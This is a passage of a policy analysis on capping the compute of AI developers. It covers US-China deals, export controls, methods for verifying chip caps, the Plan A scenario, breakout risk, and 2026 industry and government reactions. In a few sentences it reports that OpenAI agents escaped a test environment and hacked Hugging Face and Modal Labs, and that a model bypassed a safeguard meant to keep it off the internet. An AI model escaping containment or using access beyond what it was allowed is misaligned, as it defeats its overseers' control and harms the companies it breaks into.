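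Such a deal also might not last. China might sign to avoid an American trade penalty, then build up its own chip industry and find other export markets until the threat no longer mattered. By then, China would need other reasons to keep the agreement.

### Limiting new data centres

A proposal by Albert Wenger, a technology investor, relies more on shared benefits. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, calls for a treaty limiting how many gigawatts of additional data centres the United States and China build. Wenger argues that self-improving AI systems will need huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. The treaty could let other countries, which are far behind, build more to serve their own populations.

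Wenger thinks both sides would gain. Companies are years away from making full use of current models, so the returns to racing are shrinking while the spending keeps growing. The United States would have time to fix its energy policy, and China to build up demand at home and depend less on exports. It isn't obvious how building fewer data centres would help China do that. Wenger also expects the stock market to fall, but prefers a managed correction now to a worse one later.

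The post gives no figures and does not say whether the two countries would get the same allowance. If a leader with 100 units of compute and a follower with 10 could each add 10 units, the leader would go from having 10 times the follower's compute to 5.5 times. If each could add 10%, the ratio would not change. Equal additions could therefore be a reasonable compromise, because the leader keeps everything it has while the follower steadily catches up in relative terms.

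An equal allowance in gigawatts would still give the follower less new computing power, because Huawei's chips do about half as much computing per megawatt as recent Nvidia ones. If the leader gained 10 units of computing power, the follower might gain only 5, and the leader's advantage would then be about 7.3 to 1. A limit on new buildings would also let both countries put better chips into old ones. And because the limit applies to countries, one company could take all of a country's new capacity.

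The exemption for other countries could also become a large loophole. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If Malaysia were exempt, Chinese and American developers could expand there. The treaty would have to count capacity there against the country whose companies use it, while leaving Malaysia free to build for its own use.

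### Caps that one country imposes on others

The United States already limits other countries' compute without their consent, through export controls on chips. The most elaborate attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and major chip-making partners could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most countries fell in between, and the rule gave them several kinds of limit:

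- **Per country:** about 49,900 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, whatever the country's size. India and Yemen would have had the same allocation.
- **Per company from those countries:** up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027, for companies that met strict security requirements and cut their supply links with China.
- **Small orders:** up to about 1,700 without a licence, not counted towards the country's total.

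The rule also limited where American companies put their chips. To build freely in the middle tier, a company had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, at least 75% in the United States and the other top-tier countries combined, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Because these limits were percentages of a company's total compute, larger companies could place more chips abroad. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's national allocation.

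Each country's allocation was a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of the world total would shrink every year. The roughly 50,000 H100s that a country could import were equivalent to about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and CSIS expected further hardware improvements to halve that number by 2027. CSIS says the aim was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier.

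CSIS predicted that countries capped by the US AI diffusion rule would resent it, even those with no realistic chance of leading in AI. A country that was never going to win could still object to being told "you are not allowed to try". Capped countries might turn to China, or build a cheaper AI industry of their own around open models. Allies and the chip industry did protest. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

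In March 2026 the press reported on a draft US rule that would have tied chip export licences to the size of the purchase. According to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, orders of fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips would have gone through a simplified procedure. Larger orders would have needed approval from Washington before the buyer could apply for a licence. For more than 200,000 chips going to one buyer (roughly 760,000 H100-equivalents), the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a matching investment in American AI.

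So the draft let anyone grow, but under tougher conditions at each step. Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at IFP, said its worldwide scope raised the concern that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March. Fudan University concludes that Washington wants to decide which countries and companies may have large amounts of compute. That is a fair description of what the rule would have done, though its drafters might not have put it that way.

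The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and replaces its worldwide tiers with narrower controls. Unless an exception applies, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked, so a Chinese company could perhaps stay under it by renting a little less at each of several unconnected sites.

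Sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says this is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. According to Stan, Chinese companies can still use computing power rented abroad for content recommendation systems and rent capacity inside the United States.

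A separate policy, issued in January 2026, covers chips sold directly to China. It lets BIS consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, under conditions that include a 50% cap on sales and a ban on military use.

### Leverage or mistrust

Supporters of export controls argue that China will accept a cap only if it expects to lose the AI race without one. They say that if the United States gave China equal access to chips first, China would have less reason to agree and the United States would have nothing left to trade. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, similarly argues that an effective agreement is impossible while China believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisals for breaking the rules.

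The leverage the controls provide depends on what China can achieve without American chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares two policies. In one, President Trump trades controls for other things and lets Chinese companies rent compute from the large American cloud companies. In the other, the United States enforces its controls strictly, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese companies could use.

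| | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Controls traded | 5 times | 3 times |
| Controls enforced | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a very large difference if China's chip industry struggles and a much smaller one if it succeeds. The table's figures suggest that China might accept a freeze at 10 to 1 if it expected to be 17 times behind in 2030, because the freeze would be an improvement, much as 60% was for Japan. If it expected to be only 3 or 5 times behind, the same freeze would be a bad deal.

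The two governments may also disagree about how large the American compute advantage would be without a deal. If Washington expects 17 to 1 and Beijing expects 5 to 1, no ratio gives both of them more than they expect from continuing to race. They could still agree to caps if both feared a disaster enough or wanted to save money. But they could disagree about the future ratio for years, since nobody can yet tell how well Chinese chip production will go. Rhodium Group expects American policy to end up somewhere between the two scenarios, which would let both sides stay optimistic.

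Critics think the controls make agreement harder. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that they have blocked an international system for AI safety, and that such a system would be worth little without China. In a forum post, alesziergler adds that controls give China less reason to behave like a normal member of the international community, and suggests that China is as unlikely as the United States to accept a subordinate position in AI.

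American policy has given China some reason for suspicion. According to Asia Society, the Biden administration's declared aim was the largest possible lead in key technologies rather than a fixed one. A government with that aim would have to refuse any cap that let China catch up. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that Amodei's September plan combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, and that Beijing denounced it. Arms control also has an unfortunate precedent from China's point of view. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons, and hearing in reply, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

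Export controls on chips can give the United States leverage only if it is willing to relax some of them. Otherwise, accepting a cap would bring China no relief from them. The United States could, for example, license more chips each year that China stayed under an agreed limit. China could then narrow the gap by keeping the agreement, not only by breaking it. The United States would give up part of its lead, but it could stop issuing licences if China cheated. It could not take back chips it had already sold, so rented computing power would be safer to offer because access could be cut off. China would probably value it less for the same reason.

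The United States has shown that it will trade export controls, though not for restraint in AI. In November 2025 it suspended a rule that extended export restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklists. Kharon reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was "in return for" China's suspension of its licensing system for rare earths. If China can get controls lifted by supplying minerals, it has little reason to limit its own AI developers for the same relief.

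## Checking that the other side keeps its cap

If the United States licensed more chip exports to China for every year that China stayed under an agreed cap, it would have to check each year that China had complied. China would want to check American developers too. The evidence they would need depends on the kind of cap, and most published work on verification deals with caps on training runs.

### What inspectors would have to know

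Checking a compute cap means finding out how many AI chips exist, where they are, which organisation controls them, and what they are running.

| | Cap on each developer | Limit on each training run |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Needed | Needed |
| Where they are | Needed | Needed |
| Who controls them | Essential, because the cap applies to one organisation's total | Useful mainly for knowing whom to hold responsible |
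| What they are running | Needed only if the cap exempts some uses | Essential, because the limit applies to the run itself |

The hard part of checking a per-entity cap is deciding which chips a developer controls. Suppose a developer may use at most 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It owns 200,000, rents 700,000 from one cloud company and 500,000 from another, and holds half of a joint venture that has 300,000. Its total is 1.4 million if the joint venture doesn't count, 1.55 million if half of it counts, and 1.7 million if all of it does. Unless the agreement says how to treat joint ventures, inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know whether the developer had kept its cap.

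Rented chips are hard to count because they can pass from one customer to another within hours without moving, so a cap on their use has to cover a period. Over a 90-day quarter, 1.5 million H100-equivalents come to 3.24 billion chip-hours. Cloud companies already bill their customers, so inspectors could compare their records with the developers' records. If a developer declares 700,000 rented chips and its cloud company declares renting it 900,000, at least one of the figures is wrong. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, this comparison would matter more than any count of their own hardware.

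Identifying a developer's subsidiaries requires checking company registers, shareholdings and contracts. A government can demand these documents from companies in its own country and prosecute anyone who lies, so IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be feasible today without new technology. Enforcement between the United States and China is much harder, because each government would have to open its companies' accounts to its main rival, and a state can direct a laboratory without owning shares in it. A cap on each country's total compute would avoid most of this work, but the chips that its companies rent abroad would still have to be traced.

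Existing proposals contain little about who controls the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the methods in eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are. Only two would make cloud companies check who their customers are. Four set numerical limits, but on training or processing speed rather than on what one company may hold.

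### Which methods work now

| Method | What it can show | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | All four things, if they are true | Yes |
| Chip accounting | How many chips exist and who bought them | Largely |
| Satellite images and power data | Where large sites are | Yes |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Yes, with permission to enter |
| Monitoring devices in data centres | What the chips are running | No |

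Declarations come first, because they tell inspectors what to check. They need a legal duty to report but no new equipment.

Chip accounting checks declarations against production and sales records. It works unusually well for AI chips because few companies make them or their main components. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

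A million untracked chips would be about 5% of the current total. If the total tripled each year and inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to its data centre, the untracked share would fall to about half a percent in two years. It would stay at 5% under an agreement that stopped the total from growing. This is a good reason to start tracking chips now, before anyone has agreed to a cap.

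The uncertainty is greatest for China. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting, but its low and high estimates of the true number differ by about 1.3 million. That gap is slightly larger than the number of H100-equivalents Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission, mainly because big data centres need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. This detection threshold comes from one open-source analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might still escape notice if a government hid it. Satellites are also better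 at finding data centres than at showing how much computing hardware they contain. For Huawei's Horinger campus, the high estimate based on satellite images was about four times the low one.

An undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would be a very serious problem for some limits and a minor one for others. It could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the two draft treaties allow for training one system, in a little over a day. But it would put a developer already at a cap of 1.5 million H100-equivalents only 0.7% over. A per-entity cap set near the size of today's largest developers is therefore much easier to check for hidden sites than a strict limit on training runs, though harder to check for hidden ownership.

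Electricity records can support satellite evidence because data centres draw a lot of power day and night. But some factories do too, and the records usually belong to a utility that would have to cooperate. Scher and colleagues would add interviews and intelligence from human sources.

Inspections could begin at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. The alternative is to build chips whose location can be verified remotely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also states that the amount, location and allocation of compute can be verified now or soon.

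Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If *k* of *N* declared chips are not as declared, a sample of about 2.3 × *N*/*k* chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considered a future with 2.5 billion chips in which a serious violation needed 10,000 to 100,000. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. By Baker's estimate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, examines about 140,000 items a year. With today's 20 million chips and a violation of 100,000, a sample of 460 would be enough. The method works only for chips that inspectors can reach, so it cannot replace the search for undeclared sites.

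The least developed method is monitoring what chips do. IFP describes security features built into chips, spot checks that rerun a small sample of the work, and devices that measure a data centre's power draw to infer what kind of work is running. Another idea is a trusted AI system that inspects confidential records, reports only whether a company has broken the agreement, and then wipes its memory. None of these is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

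*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a verification system that could in principle use off-the-shelf parts in existing data centres and keep confidential data inside the building, provided that guards and inspectors control physical access. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated privacy-preserving verification using code that both sides could inspect. Code has an advantage over human inspectors and evaluators embedded in a company, because people remember things they were not supposed to learn.

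A simple cap on chips could start without monitoring. It would need monitoring if it exempted some uses, as it might for Google's advertising systems, or if its purpose was to prevent particular dangerous work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the amount of training compute or the share of compute used for training, reveal too little to rule out covert AI development. That is a fair objection to relying on a cap for safety, but it has less force for people who want to limit one company's power, because they care about the total.

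Military sites would be the hardest to open to inspectors. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political difficulties. A cap could exempt those devices, since one weapon carries few chips, but it could hardly exempt a military data centre with 100,000 chips.

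### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a detailed plan that relies on such checks, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and its authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A limits how capable AI systems may become and lets total compute grow, so it is not a per-entity cap. But a reciprocal cap would need many of the same arrangements:

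1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, declare where existing ones are, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
2. New training stops for a time.
3. Training resumes under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, and developers publish their research.
4. Each country puts its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed. American ones go to Mongolia and Chinese ones to Canada.

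Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, reports the project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips (*Introducing Plan A*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Most are in data centres too large to hide easily, and governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, puts the figure at about 99% in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

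The 98.5% figure is more optimistic than the public evidence, which leaves around 5% of chips unaccounted for. But governments have better records than the public, and the plan assumes a deal in about 2029, when today's missing chips should be a much smaller share of the total. Even so, 1.5% of today's stock would be 300,000 chips, about a sixth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Alexander reports the project's calculation that a secret programme with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

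Kokotajlo estimates that monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion initially and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $40 million to $400 million for a $40 billion data centre. These sums are small for the industry, but they are estimates for equipment that Alexander says would take another one to two years to get ready.

Many criticisms of Plan A are political. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists the objections that America would never do it and that China would never do it. It also quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country because it is a "soft target for the US". Mowshowitz doubts that this is an especially hard part of the problem if Canada gains enough economically. The plan's authors put the chance of something like it happening at only 5–20%.

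*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains in detail how to make compute visible but includes no real procedures for making decisions. It is unclear what would happen if American regulators thought a new training method was dangerous and Chinese regulators disagreed. This objection is strong against a limit on capability but weaker against a compute cap, because once the two sides have agreed how to count compute, a developer has either exceeded the cap or it hasn't.

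One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to restrict the publication of research. The commenter fears that researchers will publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres much less useful. The AI Futures Project replied that limits on what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

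### Breakout

Breakout is how fast a party could exceed its limit after leaving an agreement or deciding to cheat. It is a serious problem for Plan A because the plan holds back software while compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, estimates that total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times as fast. On these estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

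The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to deter each country from breaking its cap. Davidson doubts that the two countries could detect a violation and destroy the compute within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and race. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops each country from attacking first, but here the same fear would discourage China from punishing the United States for cheating.

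Davidson leans towards the reverse, at least at first, which is to stop adding compute and let software improve slowly. It would be easier to start building data centres later than to persuade anyone to destroy them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement goes further and would dismantle most of the chip industry, which might take 10–20 years to rebuild. The project replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then matter much more. Those chips would be 0.05% of a world total of 200 million, but 5% of a total of 2 million. More declared compute therefore makes hidden chips less important, but it also makes breakout faster.

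A per-entity cap that limits ownership is closer to Davidson's alternative, because a developer that leaves the agreement has to buy chips and build data centres. If the cap limits only use, a developer that owns 20 units and may use only 8 can switch on the other 12 the day it leaves. Idle chips also let a rival respond quickly, which may deter some cheating. But if each side knows the other could more than double its compute overnight, both have a reason to act first in a crisis.

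Under a per-entity cap, a country's other developers are another reserve. Five developers at a cap of 8 units each could merge into one project with 40 units, five times the cap, without adding any chips. Merging would take time, but inspectors who watched only the largest developer would underestimate how quickly the country could break out. A national ceiling would limit this reserve too.

As compute grows, the parties to an agreement also have less time to respond to cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause during which a country may secretly keep advancing towards the leader's frozen frontier. The more compute that country has, the sooner it gets there and the less time the other has to react. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In one of Gan's examples, this condition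 holds for just under 19 months.

### How much detection is enough

Inspectors do not need to catch every violation. They need to catch the ones that could grow large before anyone responds. Suppose a government could tolerate a rival exceeding its cap by *m* chips. The rival has *I* idle chips it can switch on at once and can add *g* more each month. If detection takes *d* months and the response takes *r* months, the agreement is safe when

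*I* + *g*(*d* + *r*) ≤ *m*.

Let *m* be 300,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of a 1.5 million cap, and let *g* be 50,000 a month. If there are no idle chips, detection and response together can take six months. If the response is to build a new data centre, which has so far taken at least four months, inspectors have at most two months to notice. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft, which members must update at least every 90 days, could be too slow by itself. With 250,000 idle chips, detection and response together can take only one month. With more than 300,000, no inspection system is fast enough, and either the agreement has to remove the idle chips or the other side has to keep a reserve of its own.

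Deterring a rival may take less detection than reassuring the side that keeps its cap. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 3 when both cap, 4 if it cheats successfully, and 1 if the other side notices in time and both go back to racing. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of timely detection reaches one in three. But the country that keeps its cap gets 0 if its rival cheats successfully, so it may refuse to rely on a one-in-three chance of catching it, especially if it thinks the rival is reckless or badly informed about the odds.

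The margin *m* also depends on why the government wanted the cap. A government that worries about falling behind may be able to ignore an undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided inspectors can establish that there aren't thirty more. A government that fears a single training run could end in disaster may not be able to tolerate even one such site.

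## How US officials and developers responded

No federal official or leading American developer appears to have commented publicly on a cap on the total compute one company may hold. In 2026 they responded instead to proposals to slow AI development, stop building data centres, or block dangerous models. Several of their objections would also apply to a compute cap, so their responses give some idea of how they would receive one.

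### A California bill on self-improving AI

A California bill probably comes closest to a per-entity cap. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026 with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Becker's office calls it a pacing bill in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

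These developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between research, serving customers and reducing risks, and independent evaluators would check the figures. Larsen and Dean had proposed something similar in November.

Accounts of the bill differ on whether the cap would apply from the start. Focal News describes a cap that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review quarterly. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office could set compute limits only after making regulatory findings and considering less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) says the office could intervene if AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. If the cap depends on such a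 danger, it might never take effect.

The quarterly reviews would matter a lot because the cap is a share of each company's own compute. A developer that triples its compute every year has about 32% more each quarter. To hold that developer's research compute steady, the office would have to lower the cap from 15% to 11.4% after one quarter and 8.7% after two. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

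The limit would be unilateral, since none of the reported conditions concerns China. Bonta says California has a particular duty to lead because the industry is based there, and that he does not expect Congress to act soon. His office sued OpenAI in November over experimental models that escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face and other systems.

Another Democratic state senator, Jerry McNerney, introduced a bill to temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the two senators' bills as a package that also covers emergency shutdown plans. The legislature does not start work in earnest until 4 January 2027, so it is too early to know how companies will respond. Anthropic would find it awkward to oppose the idea behind Becker's bill because Amodei had called a week earlier for a legal speed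 limit on AI that improves AI.

### What AI workers asked for in July

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

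The signatories wanted Washington to back international work on the methods and institutions that a coordinated slowdown would require. They wanted tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They did not mention a compute cap, though such tools would presumably include ways to count chips and check what they are running.

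Their reason was rivalry. Each company and each country, they wrote, is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's vice-president for AI safety and alignment signed the statement. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. Andrew Trask counted the signatures on the first evening and compared them with rough staff numbers from LinkedIn.

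| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior staff, and a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. The low percentages therefore do not mean that most employees disagreed.

Several signatories from OpenAI also said who they thought would have to act. Leo Gao wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so everyone has to coordinate. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the 2025 case for regulating developers rather than models, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Jason Wolfe wanted to start with more openness about how companies train their models and use them internally, while also building the capacity for verifiable international coordination. Geoff Penington mentioned antitrust law as one of the difficulties.

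The signatories Gao and Ball say they want to slow down, or at least to be able to, provided others do the same. This describes something closer to an assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma Axios says the laboratories face. The signatories' employers may disagree, since a company also has to consider its profits.

The statement is weaker evidence of support for any particular limit. OpenAI's endorsement puts the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the signatories for playing down the danger with phrases such as "may need". Mowshowitz thinks they were vague on purpose, so that people with different fears could all sign. Someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary could also sign as a precaution.

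Critics accused the signatories of wanting rules that would protect their employers, or of advertising how powerful their products were. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but sincere people can still propose a rule that happens to suit their employer, so it is better to judge each rule by its effects.

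### The chief executives after Amodei's essay

Within days of Amodei's September essay, Altman, Musk and other industry leaders agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Altman, who gave the most detail, called Amodei's plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

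Altman expects progress under pacing to remain rapid, but slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) are expensive. He thinks they are well worth the cost, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Altman did not make any of this depend on China, but he was agreeing to more safety work, not to fewer chips. At the end of September he said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Much of that money would presumably pay for compute.

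Hassabis also backed Amodei's September call, Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. He had offered in January to support a pause if other countries paused too, which would require China to take part.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were more guarded. When they met Trump at the White House on 29 September, their reported remarks were about making AI trustworthy rather than slowing its development. Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned." A compute cap would be particularly bad for Nvidia because it would limit how many chips its largest customers could buy.

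| | On slowing down | Would do without waiting for others | Depends on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | In favour | Outside evaluators, more safety work | Common federal standards |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | In favour | Risk reviews, audits, board oversight (accepted by Google) | A pause, if other countries and companies pause |
| Musk (SpaceXAI) | In favour | Risk reviews, audits, board oversight | Nothing specified |
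| Zuckerberg (Meta) | No clear position | The same | Nothing specified |
| Huang (Nvidia) | No clear position | The same | Nothing specified |

All five companies have accepted some safety checks without waiting for China, but Hassabis's pause depends on China. Nobody in the table has offered to limit a company's total compute, even conditionally.

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and decide how fast the technology should advance. He also opposed giving those laboratories an antitrust waiver. An agreement with China would not satisfy Gomez, because Canada might still have no say. He might have less reason to object to a per-entity cap set by governments, because Cohere is far too small to reach it.

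Anthropic's proposals to Congress are also quite different from a compute cap. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft in which the company proposed when the government should be able to block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the thresholds as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Because this limit depends on danger, it would not restrict a developer whose models stayed below those thresholds, however many chips it had.

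### Trump, Sacks and the White House Accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September. Huamani and Chan describe a White House that favours light regulation and does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. Trump also called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026).

Evidence that China was holding back would help ease the worry about losing the lead, but it would not sway people who think the danger is imaginary, since they would race whatever China did.

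The administration's alternative was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September. (As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The document is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out what it recommends to developers:

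- internal controls that track what a model can do in sensitive areas such as biology, test whether it meets safety requirements, and stop it from launching cyberattacks;
- a dedicated team to run those controls;
- an outside auditor to check that they work;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and see that the company deals with the risks they find.

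The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards. None of these terms limits compute or the speed of development. Trump backed building more data centres on the same occasion, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Deutscher points out that the six competitors had already adopted several of the practices, so complying would take little extra effort, which helps explain why they could all sign. She also notes that such controls do not always work, as when the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

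Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord "a start". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling the moment "historic and consequential". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu thinks Sacks was treating the job as finished.

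The accord has one advantage over an international agreement, in that the companies can start at once without China's consent. But this works only for measures undemanding enough to adopt alone. A cap that took away a large part of a company's compute would be much harder to introduce this way. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out stricter measures.

Sacks opposed Amodei's plan for such a law in November, according to *AI leaders beg*, calling it "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation for their own benefit. The accusation has some force against compulsory audits and tests, because they cost a small company a larger share of its budget. If they cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.04% of revenue from a company with $50 billion and 20% from one with $100 million. The accusation has less force against a per-entity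 cap, which restricts the largest companies first.

Trump sounded more flexible in November. "I don't mind guardrails", he said, provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Taken literally, this would allow quite strict limits, because the United States is months ahead, has roughly ten times China's compute, and could give up much of its lead without falling behind. But Trump did not say which guardrails he had in mind. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, and a binding compute cap would almost certainly count as robust regulation.

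### Congress before and after the midterms

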